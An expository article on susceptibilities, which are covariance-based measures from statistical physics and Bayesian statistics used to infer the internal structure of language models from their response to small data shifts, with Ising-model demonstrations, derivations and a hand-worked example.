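# Susceptibilities: Reading the Internal Structure of Neural Networks from Their Response to Changes in Data

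## Networks, posteriors and the idea of a mid-level description

In the study of neural networks, a susceptibility is a number describing how one part of a trained network would respond to a slight change in the training data. The name and the mathematics come from statistical physics, where a magnet's susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes as an external magnetic field grows. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Structural Inference*. They work at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation that has also produced most of the later work.

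The method is to measure such responses for many parts of a network and many pieces of text, then look for parts that respond alike. Researchers hope that these parts form modules, working units larger than a single neuron or attention head but much smaller than the whole network. This is still an open question. The first evidence came from a model with 3 million weights, which is tiny by present standards.

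### Weights, loss and attention heads

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output is a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probability.

The usual measure of error is the per-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty about the right token gives zero. The population loss, written L(w), is the average of this loss over the whole distribution from which the training text comes, where w stands for all the network's weights. Nobody has the whole distribution, so researchers average over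 a finite sample and call the result the empirical loss.

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between positions in the text. A head is a block of weights that, at each position, computes how relevant each earlier token is and copies in a mixture of information from the relevant ones. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. The transformer that Baker and colleagues studied has two layers of eight heads and lacks the other processing blocks that full-sized models have. Sixteen heads are few enough that earlier researchers had already worked out what several of them do.

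The best understood mechanism in such a model is the induction circuit, which uses two heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", for which the circuit makes the continuation "sat on the mat" more likely. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the head in the later layer matches the current token against this information, finds the position of "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because before the copying step the position of "sat" and the second "cat" share no information that could link them.

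The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred in training, so the circuit is easy to detect. Olsson and colleagues feed the network a random sequence twice and check whether, on the second pass, a head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's probability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses a version of this check, counting a head as an induction head if its average attention to the right token exceeds 0.3. For one sequence length, its ordinary comparison models had 13 to 15 such heads, which shows that many heads in a larger network can carry out the same simple copying rule.

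### A distribution over weights

Training ends with one particular setting of the weights, a checkpoint. To find out how the network depends on its data, the susceptibility programme studies how the loss changes when the weights vary slightly around the checkpoint. It describes this variation in the weights with a probability distribution. One could also change the data, train again and compare, but retraining takes a lot of compute, and the randomness in each run can hide a small effect.

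The distribution assigns to each setting of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) multiplied by a prior, which represents how plausible that setting was before any data came in. Here n is the number of training examples and β is a positive factor that the researcher chooses. Their product nβ, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the distribution penalises higher loss. If two settings are equally plausible beforehand and their losses differ by 0.01, the worse one is about 37 per cent as probable as the better one at nβ = 100, and less than 0.01 per cent as probable at nβ = 1,000.

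Statisticians call this distribution a posterior. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of finding a physical system in a configuration with a certain energy. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in their primer *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, match the weights to the configuration and the population loss to the energy. At high temperature every configuration is about equally likely, and at low temperature the system settles near its energy minima. Physicists justify the formula by how systems of very many particles behave over time, while the justification for networks is Bayes' theorem. If β equals 1 and the empirical loss replaces the population loss, the expression is exactly the ordinary Bayesian posterior given the data.

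The full posterior covers every network that the architecture could become, which is far too much to sample, and researchers usually want to know about one checkpoint. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore add a term that penalises distance from the checkpoint. The resulting local posterior favours weights that are near the trained ones and have low loss, and researchers use it to estimate susceptibilities in practice.

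One objection is that networks do not learn by sampling from a posterior, since an optimiser follows a single path through the space of weights in small steps. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), whose experiments disturb the optimiser and then continue training, explicitly distinguishes a susceptibility, which is an average over a posterior around the current weights, from continued training, which the network actually undergoes. Strictly, then, a susceptibility describes an idealised learner near the checkpoint. It may well predict what real training would do, but this has to be tested by experiment and cannot be inferred from the analogy with physics.

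### Between one number and one circuit

The simplest description of a trained network is its loss, a single number that measures how well the network predicts but not how it does so. Two networks with equal loss may have learned quite different things.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a more informative number of the same kind. It measures a model's effective complexity from the way its loss behaves near the checkpoint. The nearby weights whose loss is within some small tolerance of the checkpoint's form a region, which shrinks when the tolerance is halved. If the LLC is 1, the region shrinks to half its volume; if the LLC is a quarter, it keeps about 84 per cent. Lau and colleagues describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error is halved. A low LLC means that many different settings of the weights perform almost equally well,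 and in that sense the network is simple.

The LLC can reveal differences between networks that the training loss doesn't. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most of the training losses fell to nearly zero, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLCs, along with better accuracy on unseen images. However, the LLC is one number for the whole network, so a change in it shows that the network has become simpler or more complex, but not which heads changed or what they now do.

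Researchers doing circuit analysis start with a behaviour, such as copying a repeated phrase, and trace how particular attention heads produce it. Their accounts can be very precise, but they are laborious and cover one behaviour at a time. Olsson and colleagues had a nearly complete account of attention-only models with one or two layers. To argue that induction heads matter beyond those models, they analysed 34 transformers and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. For large models, they still rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational.

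An account of one circuit can also be correct in every detail and give little indication of others that nobody has looked for. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the heads that copy token by token, and the models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A second set of heads, which copies whole words or concepts, had been operating in parallel.

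Alignment researchers have a practical reason to want a mid-level description. Most methods for making a model behave well work by choosing its training data, and developers then judge the result from the model's behaviour. A description of the network's working parts and the data each depends on might let developers see the structure that training has produced inside the model and correct it before it causes harm.

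Timaeus describes its tools as a progression toward finer resolution. The LLC came first, then refined LLCs, which measure the complexity of one part of a network or its complexity on one kind of data, and then susceptibilities, which measure the response to much smaller changes in the data. This approach starts with measurements of the whole network and divides them up, whereas circuit analysis builds up from individual heads and neurons.

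### A lattice with hidden walls

Physicists have long faced a similar difficulty. A piece of metal contains too many particles to inspect one by one, so they apply a small outside influence and measure how some average quantity changes. When the influence is small enough, the change is proportional to it, and the constant of proportionality is called the susceptibility. The theory of such changes is called linear response. The pattern of susceptibilities can reveal the material's internal organisation.

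The response of a system in equilibrium to a small push can be predicted from its spontaneous fluctuations, without applying the push. *Fluctuation-Response Relations* (2015) calls this a key result in statistical mechanics. Suppose that in an undisturbed magnet one particular atom and a distant region usually point the same way. A weak field that favours "up" at that atom makes all configurations with the atom up a little more probable, and in most of those the region points up too, so the region's average rises. If the two fluctuate independently, the field at the atom does not change the region's average. The response can therefore be predicted by observing the undisturbed system and measuring the covariance, a statistic that captures how quantities vary together. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the corresponding explanation for networks, where the push is a change in the data and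 the fluctuations are those of the weights under the posterior.

Elliott and Murfet demonstrate the principle on the Ising model, a century-old simplification of a magnet. The model is a square grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. Heat flips spins at random while the attraction between neighbours lines them up, and Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science* describes the model as a struggle between the two. At high temperature the spins are arranged randomly. When the inverse temperature β rises past about 0.44, the critical point, order spreads across the whole grid. An observable is any quantity that depends on the configuration and whose average one tracks. Here it is the magnetisation of a region, which is the sum of its spins.

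In the first experiment, the grid has 20 by 20 sites, with a column of blocked sites down the middle forming a wall with a single gap. Opposite edges of the grid are joined, so the two halves are also connected the long way round. Elliott and Murfet choose one probe spin in the left half and estimate its covariance with the magnetisation of each half, using 20,000 sample configurations at each temperature. At high temperature both covariances are small, because even neighbouring spins hardly influence one another. For β between about 0.3 and 0.4, the covariance with the left half grows while that with the right half stays low, and the ratio between them peaks above 25. The two covariances are then enough to tell which side of the wall the probe is on. Close to the critical point, however, correlations become so long-ranged that they pass through the gap, and the ratio falls toward 1.

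In the second experiment, Elliott and Murfet again take a 20 by 20 grid, but now they block the sites along the edge so that the grid doesn't wrap around, and put a horizontal wall across the right half. Region A is the open left half, region B lies above the wall on the right, and region C lies below it. B and C each share an open border with A, but no spin in B is next to a spin in C. Each region contains two of the six probe spins. The covariances of each probe with each region's magnetisation form the response matrix, which has six rows and three columns. At β = 0.44 the matrix is roughly as follows.

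| Probe spins | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, upper half | 25–41 | about 15 | about 3 |
| In A, lower half | 25–41 | about 4 | about 13 |
| In B (two probes) | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| In C (two probes) | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Someone who had never seen the grid could sketch its layout from the eighteen numbers in this matrix. Every probe varies most strongly with its own region. The values of 0 to 1 between B and C indicate the wall, and the moderate values between those regions and A show that any influence from B on C must pass through A. The matrix also contains some information about position within a region, since the upper probe in A responds with B and the lower one with C.

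The sketch would depend partly on the experimenters' choices, though. Elliott and Murfet knew where the walls were and drew the three regions to match, so the matrix only had to show which probe belongs to which region and how the regions connect. The picture would have been blurrier if the three regions had straddled the wall. It also depends on the temperature. Near the critical point, the first experiment loses the contrast between the two sides of its wall, while the second, on a grid of the same size, shows a sharp contrast. The best temperature depends on the layout, which is what one is trying to discover in a real application.

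To apply all this to a neural network, one replaces the parts of the lattice as follows.

| Ising lattice | Neural network |
|---|---|
| A setting of all the spins | A setting of all the weights |
| Energy | Population loss |
| Boltzmann distribution | Posterior over weights |
| A weak field on one probe spin | A little more training weight on some of the data |
| A region of the grid | A component: a chosen subset of the weights, such as one attention head |
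| The region's magnetisation | The component loss: the excess loss when only that component's weights vary |
| Response matrix of probes and regions | Response matrix of data probes and components |

A probe can be as broad as computer code or legal text, or as narrow as a single token in a single context. Here too, the researchers choose the components in advance, based on the architecture, and the network's real divisions may not follow the boundaries between heads. Several heads may form one unit, as in the induction circuit, in which case their columns in the matrix should look similar. If a single head does two unrelated jobs, its column will mix them.

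### Four tests for a mid-level description

Baker and colleagues take from condensed matter physics a definition of internal structure as whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside perturbations. The definition is convenient, but by itself it would make any pattern in a response matrix count as structure, including one that the sampling procedure produced by accident. On the lattice, the patterns can be compared with a known layout. A language model has no known layout, so the claim that susceptibilities reveal modules needs other support, for which four tests seem reasonable.

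The description should separate parts of the network that have different functions. Where circuit analysis has already identified a few heads, we can check whether the response matrix sorts them correctly without using that knowledge. Baker and colleagues report that their matrix distinguishes induction heads from heads that handle multigrams, which are common short sequences of tokens. This is a fair test, but it covers only the parts that somebody already understands, which are a small minority in any large model.

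A mid-level description should also be stable. If a researcher trains the same architecture from a different random seed, or changes the sampler's temperature or other settings, the same groupings should return, though a different head may do a given job. The Ising experiments show how much the results can depend on temperature alone. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* makes the related criticism that the susceptibility framework does not test whether a response is reproducible, because it includes no independent continuation of training whose variability could be compared with the differences between checkpoints. Repeating the sampling shows how noisy the estimate is for one checkpoint, but a second training run could still give different results.

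Third, susceptibilities must add information that measurements requiring less computation don't provide. The obvious alternatives are the per-token loss and ablation, which means disabling a head and recording how much the loss rises. Baker and colleagues found only a very small correlation between per-token susceptibilities and either of these, and rightly conclude that the signal is not redundant. But random noise would also be uncorrelated with both, so the finding is weak evidence of added information until the other tests have shown that there is a signal.

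The most demanding test of the description is whether it predicts the effects of interventions. A susceptibility is by definition a forecast of what a change in the data would do, and one can check it by making the change and training the network. Wang and Murfet, in *Patterning* (2026), use the response matrix in this way to connect changes in the data with changes in structure. An artefact of the sampler would be unlikely to pass this test, so success is stronger evidence than suggestive plots. However, a forecast can be right about each head separately while the grouping of heads into modules is wrong. A convincing case for modules would need an intervention that changes a whole group together and leaves the rest of the network largely unchanged.

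## The susceptibility: definition, formula and a worked example

Suppose a developer replaces one per cent of a language model's training text with computer code. The posterior then assigns slightly more probability to weight settings that predict code well, which slightly shifts the average of any observable. The susceptibility is the rate at which that average changes with the fraction of text replaced, when that fraction is very small.

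### A small change in the data

Let q be the distribution of the original training data and q′ a second distribution, the probe, which might be code alone. The mixed distribution is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

where h is the fraction of the data that now comes from the probe. At h = 0 nothing has changed, and at h = 0.01 the probe has displaced one per cent of the original data. The total stays the same, so more code means less of everything else.

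The population loss is an average over the data. The loss under the mixture is therefore a mixture of two losses. If L′(w) is the average loss on the probe, then

L^h(w) = (1 − h)L(w) + hL′(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), with ΔL = L′ − L.

ΔL(w) is the amount by which a network with weights w predicts the probe worse than it predicts the original data. Putting L^h in place of L gives the perturbed posterior, in which the probability of w is proportional to exp(−nβL^h(w)) times the prior. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of an observable φ under this distribution, and ⟨φ⟩ for its average at h = 0. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility of φ to the probe as

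χ = (1/nβ) · ∂⟨φ⟩_h/∂h, evaluated at h = 0.

Here ∂/∂h is the rate of change as h varies. A real shift of size h should change the average of φ by about nβ·h·χ. The division by nβ is a convention that keeps a constant factor out of later formulas. The susceptibility χ still depends on the inverse temperature, which determines how far the posterior spreads.

### Why the response is a covariance

A short calculation lets us write the susceptibility using only the posterior for the old data, although the definition seems to require a second posterior for the new data.

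The average ⟨φ⟩_h is a ratio, N(h)/Z(h). The numerator N(h) is the integral over all weight settings of φ(w) exp(−nβL^h(w)) times the prior. The denominator Z(h) is the same integral without φ, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. Since L^h = L + hΔL, differentiating the exponential with respect to h multiplies it by −nβΔL(w). Doing this inside both integrals, setting h = 0 and dividing by Z(0) gives

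N′(0)/Z(0) = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and Z′(0)/Z(0) = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩.

By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z). At h = 0 the ratio N/Z is just ⟨φ⟩, so

∂⟨φ⟩_h/∂h = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL under the original posterior. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

The formula has a minus sign because extra probe data makes weight settings that do badly on the probe less probable. If settings with large φ tend to do badly on the probe, the average of φ falls.

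The right-hand side uses only the original posterior, so no retraining is needed. A researcher draws one collection of weight settings, computes φ and the probe loss at each, and takes the covariance. For a second probe, the researcher evaluates the new loss at the same settings, without sampling again.

In *PosCoSeA*, Ohkubo and Iba (2026) compared the covariance formula with actual refitting on simulated datasets of 50, 100 and 200 counts. They fitted a regression model that deliberately left out one source of variation in the data. They then removed each observation in turn, refitted the model, and recorded how far the average of the regression coefficients moved. The changes the formula predicted from the original posterior samples correlated strongly with the actual changes at all three sizes. Because they refitted the model by sampling a new posterior, the comparison does not test whether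 the formula predicts the effects of continued training.

### The same identity in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians knew this result long before anyone applied it to attention heads. They wanted to know how much a conclusion depends on debatable assumptions or a few unusual observations. Elliott and Murfet identify the formula with Gustafson's local case sensitivity, which is the derivative of a posterior average with respect to the weight given to one observation.

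The cited paper, Gustafson (1996), *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, varies the prior and keeps the data fixed. Gustafson adds a small function u to the prior density π and shows that the posterior average of a quantity g changes at a rate equal to the posterior covariance of g and u/π. The result extends easily to changes in the data, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times a term for the data, and a slight change in either one multiplies that product by a factor close to 1.

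*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) proves the identity for any smooth perturbation of the log posterior. The main condition, which is mild, allows the derivative to move inside the integral, as it did above. The paper also lists earlier versions of the identity, going back to Diaconis and Freedman (1986).

The closest precedent is Giordano and Broderick (2023), *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*. One of their examples is a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election from opinion polls, which could have been different if the pollsters had reached different people. For each observation, they compute the covariance between the forecast and that observation's log-likelihood, using a single run of the sampler for all observations. Their formula has no minus sign because the log-likelihood is the negative of the loss. They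 also differentiate along a mixture of two data distributions, as in the definition of q_h.

Baker and colleagues' work is therefore new in its choice of observable, φ. If φ is the loss on another piece of data, the covariance is a Bayesian influence function, which relates data to data. Baker and colleagues instead tie φ to one part of the network.

### The component loss

Split the weights into two groups, w = (u, v), where v contains the weights of the chosen component C and u contains all the others. The trained checkpoint is w* = (u*, v*). The component loss is

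φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)].

The term in brackets is the loss minus the loss at the checkpoint. The symbol δ is a Dirac delta, an idealised spike that is zero everywhere except at u = u*, so an average containing it includes only the settings in which every weight outside the component has its trained value.

If only the component's weights vary, the average excess loss multiplied by nβ is the usual estimate of the component's refined local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of its complexity. The observable's susceptibility therefore measures how this estimate responds to a change in the data, although the observable itself still uses the loss on the original distribution.

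The delta makes φ_C awkward to compute, because a random draw from the full posterior will practically never have u exactly equal to u*. Researchers therefore sample the component's weights separately with all the others fixed. Elliott and Murfet show that the susceptibility then becomes, up to a constant factor for each component,

−(⟨K ΔL⟩_C − ⟨K⟩_C ⟨ΔL⟩),

where K is the excess loss, the subscript C marks averages in which only the component varies, and the last average runs over the full posterior. The full posterior comes in because a change in the data also changes how probable it is that the other weights are near their trained values.

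Because the expression above mixes two distributions, a component can have a non-zero response to a probe it does not influence. If the probe's loss, relative to the average, does not depend on the component, then ΔL is a constant c when only the component varies, and an ordinary covariance would be zero. The expression instead equals −⟨K⟩_C (c − ⟨ΔL⟩), which generally isn't zero, because varying the other weights can still change the loss on the probe. A non-zero response is therefore not enough to show that a head takes part in predicting something. The factor (c − ⟨ΔL⟩) is the same for every component that has no influence on the probe, so these responses share a sign across heads. Differences between heads are therefore better evidence than any single head's response.

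### From single tokens to any shift

The narrowest possible probe is one token in one context. Let x be the context, y the token that follows, and ℓ_(x,y)(w) = −log p(y|x, w) the per-token loss. If q′ always produces this pair, then L′ is simply ℓ_(x,y), and the formula gives the per-token susceptibility of component C:

χ^C_(x,y) = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_(x,y) − L].

The susceptibility depends on the context as well as the token. Baker and colleagues found that, for one first-layer head in their small transformer, the values for the token "to" in scientific papers form two separate clusters. The values are typically positive where "to" is an ordinary English word and negative where it is part of a typesetting command in a formula.

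Per-token values are enough to reconstruct the response to any broader probe. The loss on q′ is the average of the per-token losses, weighted by how often q′ produces each pair, so

ΔL = Σ q′(x,y) [ℓ_(x,y) − L].

The covariance of φ_C with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. It follows that

χ^C(q′) = Σ q′(x,y) χ^C_(x,y).

For example, the response to legal text is the average of the per-token susceptibilities over legal text. If q′ is the original distribution q, the mixture changes nothing and the response is zero, so per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution.

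Baker and colleagues tested the averaging rule by estimating each head's response to each of their datasets directly and comparing it with the mean of the per-token values. The probe in the direct estimates was only 10 per cent new data, so the per-token means should have been ten times as large. The best-fitting line had a slope of 9.794, and the correlation was 0.958. This is good evidence that the two calculations agree. But both depend on the same sampling method, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to the two.

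### Three weight settings and two tokens

The calculation can be done by hand for a network with one component and three possible weight settings. The settings have excess losses K = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the first is the trained checkpoint. The prior is flat, giving the three settings equal probability, and nβ = 10.

The data contain two tokens, each in a fixed context. Token A makes up 3/7 of the data and has loss 1 + 5K. Token B makes up 4/7 and has loss 1 − 2K. The population loss is then

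L = (3/7)(1 + 5K) + (4/7)(1 − 2K) = 1 + K.

Moving away from the checkpoint thus harms the prediction of A and improves that of B, with a net loss overall.

The posterior weights are proportional to exp(−10L). The common factor exp(−10) cancels, which leaves weights of 1, e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻² = 0.135. Dividing these by their sum, 1.503, gives the probabilities in the fourth column of the table. A later check uses the last column.

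| Excess loss K | Loss on A | Loss on B | Probability, original data | Probability, 1% of data moved to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.676 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.245 | 0.239 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.085 |

The component is the entire network, so the component loss is K itself, and the two posteriors no longer complicate the calculation. The average of K is ⟨K⟩ = 0.0425 and the average of its square is ⟨K²⟩ = 0.00605, so Var(K) = 0.00605 − 0.0425² ≈ 0.00424.

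For token A, the loss relative to the population loss is (1 + 5K) − (1 + K) = 4K. The covariance of K with 4K is four times the variance of K, so

χ_A = −4 × 0.00424 ≈ −0.0170.

For token B the relative loss is (1 − 2K) − (1 + K) = −3K, and

χ_B = +3 × 0.00424 ≈ +0.0127.

The frequency-weighted mean is (3/7)(−0.0170) + (4/7)(0.0127) = 0, as expected. The averaging rule also holds for other mixtures. A probe of equal parts A and B has loss 1 + 1.5K, so ΔL = 0.5K and χ = −0.0021, which is the plain average of χ_A and χ_B.

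We can check χ_A against its definition by moving 1 per cent of the data to A and recomputing the posterior. The loss becomes 1 + 1.04K, the probabilities change to those in the last column, and ⟨K⟩ falls from 0.04248 to 0.04081. Dividing this change by h = 0.01 and then by nβ = 10 gives −0.0167, close to the −0.0170 computed from the original posterior alone.

The discrepancy arises because a shift of 1 per cent is not infinitely small. Giordano and Broderick derive the next term in the expansion, which depends on how lopsided the posterior is. Here that term adds about 0.0003, which accounts for the discrepancy. The error grows with the shift. Moving 10 per cent of the data to A gives −0.0143, so the linear forecast overstates the effect by nearly a fifth. Giordano and Broderick also show that in some models whose number of parameters grows with the data, such higher-order terms stay important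 however much data there is. Neural networks have many parameters, so the range of shifts over which the linear forecast is accurate has to be established case by case.

### Expression and suppression

The signs in the example match the effect of the trained component, which makes A more likely and B less likely. As the weights move from the best setting to the worst, the probability of A falls from 37 to 14 per cent, while that of B rises from 37 to 55 per cent.

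Baker and colleagues say that a component expresses a continuation if its standardised susceptibility is negative, and suppresses it if the value is positive. Standardisation rescales the susceptibilities and includes subtracting the component's mean over the sampled tokens. In the example the mean is already zero, so the component expresses A and suppresses B. A negative value indicates support because the observable is a loss. Extra copies of A penalise the settings that predict A badly, which here are also the settings with high excess loss, so the average excess loss goes down.

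The word "suppress" can mislead, because susceptibility compares a token with the average token. If a third token has loss 1 + 0.5K and is too rare to affect L noticeably, its relative loss is −0.5K and its susceptibility is +0.0021. By the sign rule the component suppresses this token, yet moving the component away from its trained setting makes the token less probable. Baker and colleagues explain a positive value as a sign that changes which raise the overall loss make the token more probable, which is true of B but not of the third token. A positive value means only that the component supports the continuation less than it supports the average one, which can happen without active opposition.

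Other interpretability researchers use similar words differently, calling neurons "prediction" or "suppression" neurons when they directly raise or lower the network's output scores for certain tokens. In a preliminary comparison, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between those direct effects and the signs of susceptibilities. The label "expression" therefore describes how losses vary together when the weights vary, and does not imply that the head raises the token's score.

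### Why the size of a response depends on the probe

In the example, χ_A is a third larger than χ_B in absolute value entirely because of the token frequencies in the data, not because the component is more sensitive to A. With only two tokens, adding A and adding B move the data in opposite directions along a single line. The data start at 3/7 A, so a probe of pure A lies 4/7 away and a probe of pure B lies 3/7 away. The ratio of these distances is 4 to 3, the same as the ratio of the susceptibilities' absolute values.

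The general reason is that h measures the fraction of data replaced, not how much the replacement differs from the original data. A probe that is half pure A and half original data shifts the distribution in the same direction as pure A but only half as far, so its susceptibility is −0.0085 instead of −0.0170. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into the relative magnitudes of responses to different probes. A dataset very unlike the training data may produce larger responses in every head than a more similar dataset, simply because it is further from the training data.

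Stretching or shrinking the probe multiplies every component's response by the same positive number, so it changes neither the signs nor the pattern across components for that probe. However, components also have their own scales, partly because of the constant factor from the delta function, so a head with uniformly large values is not necessarily more important than its neighbours. Elliott and Murfet show that dividing each component's values by their standard deviation removes this factor exactly. It also removes any real difference in overall sensitivity between heads, leaving only the shape of each head's profile across tokens to compare.

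## What the response says about the shape of the loss

A susceptibility is a covariance under the posterior, and the data affect the posterior only through the loss. A component's response therefore depends on the shape of the loss around the checkpoint, meaning how steeply the loss rises in each direction and whether the rise is symmetric. At a high inverse temperature, the posterior covers such a small region that a few derivatives of the loss at its minimum determine the response. Below, t stands for nβ and the prior is flat, so the probability of w is proportional to exp(−tL(w)).

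### Flat directions and the influence function

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L at w*, assumed here to be its only lowest point. The eigenvalues a₁, a₂, … of H are the curvatures of L along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all positive, the loss curves upward from w* in every direction and the minimum is called non-degenerate. Near such a minimum the loss is nearly quadratic, so the posterior is nearly a Gaussian centred on w*, with variance 1/(ta_i) in direction i. Laplace's method starts from this Gaussian and adds corrections in powers of 1/t.

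Over so small a region most observables change almost linearly. For two observables φ and ψ, Elliott and Murfet derive the leading term

Cov[φ, ψ] = (1/t) Σ_i (1/a_i) ∂_iφ ∂_iψ + O(1/t²),

where ∂_iφ is the slope of φ at w* in direction i, and O(1/t²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/t².

The factor 1/a_i makes the flat directions dominate. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 100, and the observables have the same slopes in both, the flatter direction contributes 100 times as much to the response, because the posterior spreads furthest where the loss rises slowly. A token produces a large response when the network can change its prediction for that token without raising the overall loss much. If a token's loss varies only along steep directions, the response is weak even when the slopes are large.

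Setting ψ = ΔL gives the susceptibility to a shift in the data, and the result is a quantity that statisticians have used since the 1970s. Adding hΔL to the loss moves the minimum by −hH⁻¹∇ΔL, where ∇ denotes the gradient at w*. The value of φ at the minimum then changes at the rate

IF = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ΔL,

which is the classical influence function. Comparing this with the covariance gives χ = IF/t + O(1/t²). The 1/t comes from the division by nβ in the definition of χ; the posterior average itself shifts at the rate tχ, which tends to the influence function as t grows. So if an observable has a non-zero gradient at a non-degenerate minimum, its low-temperature susceptibility contains almost nothing that first and second derivatives at one point don't already give.

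### Why the component loss reaches the next order

The component loss behaves differently because its gradient at the minimum is zero. When the component is the whole network, the observable is the excess loss K = L − L(w*), which is lowest at w*, so the 1/t term vanishes. The same cancellation appears token by token. K is the average of the per-token losses, minus a constant. The covariance between two tokens' losses is generally of order 1/t, but the tokens' gradients average to zero at the minimum, so these contributions cancel in the average.

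Elliott and Murfet illustrate the next order with a single weight and the loss

L(w) = (a/2)w² + (c/6)w³ + (g/24)w⁴,

where a and g are positive and c² < 3ag, which guarantees that the only lowest point is at zero. The cubic coefficient c makes the valley lopsided.

| Quantity | Leading term | Leading term for a = c = g = 1, t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of w | −c/(2a²t) | −0.005 |
| Covariance of w with itself | 1/(at) | 0.01 |
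| Covariance of w² with w | −2c/(a³t²) | −0.0002 |

If c is positive, the loss rises more slowly to the left of zero than to the right, so the posterior has a longer tail on the left. Large values of w² then tend to come with negative w, which makes the covariance of w and w² negative. In a symmetric valley, c is zero and the contributions from the two sides cancel, so the covariance is zero. The variance of w depends only on the curvature a at leading order, because w has a nonzero slope at the minimum. Since w² has zero slope there, its covariance with w depends on c.

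With many weights, the covariance of the excess loss with the relative loss of a token z is

Cov[K, ℓ_z − L] = (1/2t²) [ Σ_i (∂_i²ℓ_z − a_i)/a_i − Σ_i (∂_iℓ_z/a_i) Σ_j T_ijj/a_j ] + O(1/t³).

The first sum compares the curvature of the token's loss with that of the population loss in each direction. In the second sum, T_ijj is a third derivative of L that measures how the curvature in direction j changes as the weights move in direction i. Training more heavily on the token moves the network's weights in direction i in proportion to −∂_iℓ_z/a_i, and the third derivatives determine whether the curvature of L increases or decreases as the weights move.

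Elliott and Murfet argue that the second sum carries the structural information, because it connects a token's gradient to particular directions of the loss. If L is exactly quadratic, T is zero and the second sum disappears. They discount the first sum because it averages to zero over the training distribution, and conclude that a purely quadratic loss gives no structured response at this order. They therefore read the structured responses that Baker and colleagues found in a small transformer as direct evidence of a cubic term.

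That conclusion is too strong. The second sum also averages to zero over the training distribution, because the average gradient is zero at the minimum, so this property doesn't distinguish the two sums. The first sum can also vary a lot between tokens, as it can between examples in linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic. If the model predicts y as wx and the loss is half the squared error, an example's curvature is x² and the bracket equals x²/E[x²] − 1, where E[x²] is the average of x² over the data. An input twice the typical size gives 3, and an input of zero gives −1. Responses can therefore differ between examples even when the loss is quadratic, though only through curvature and not gradient, so structured responses are compatible with a cubic term but don't establish that there is one.

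### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

Neural networks typically have degenerate minima, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. One example is a network with two weights in series, u and v, whose output is uvx. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to u²v², so it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the minima form a cross. At every point of the cross, the loss is flat in at least one direction, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse.

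The influence function is then undefined, since computing it would mean dividing by zero. The covariance is an average over the posterior, so it is still defined as long as the prior or the localising term keeps the weights from drifting away indefinitely. Elliott and Murfet therefore recommend restating intuitions about curvature in terms of covariances.

The average excess loss ⟨K⟩ describes the shape of a minimum even where the curvature is zero. Let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−tK(w)) over the weights. Differentiating its logarithm gives ⟨K⟩ = −d log Z/dt. At a non-degenerate minimum with d weights, Z is a Gaussian integral that shrinks as t^(−d/2), so t⟨K⟩ tends to d/2. With one weight and K = w⁴, the curvature at the minimum is zero. Substituting w = t^(−1/4)v shows that Z shrinks as t^(−1/4), so t⟨K⟩ = 1/4, half the value for one weight at a non-degenerate minimum.

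Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima, gives the general rule that, as t grows, Z shrinks in proportion to t^(−λ)(log t)^(m−1) and t⟨K⟩ tends to λ. Here λ is the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold, and m is a positive integer called its multiplicity. The volume of the region where K is below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ also determines how fast the low-loss region shrinks as ε decreases. In this theory, the expected prediction error of a Bayesian learner with n examples is about λ/n, with λ taking the place of half the number of weights in the formula for an ordinary model.

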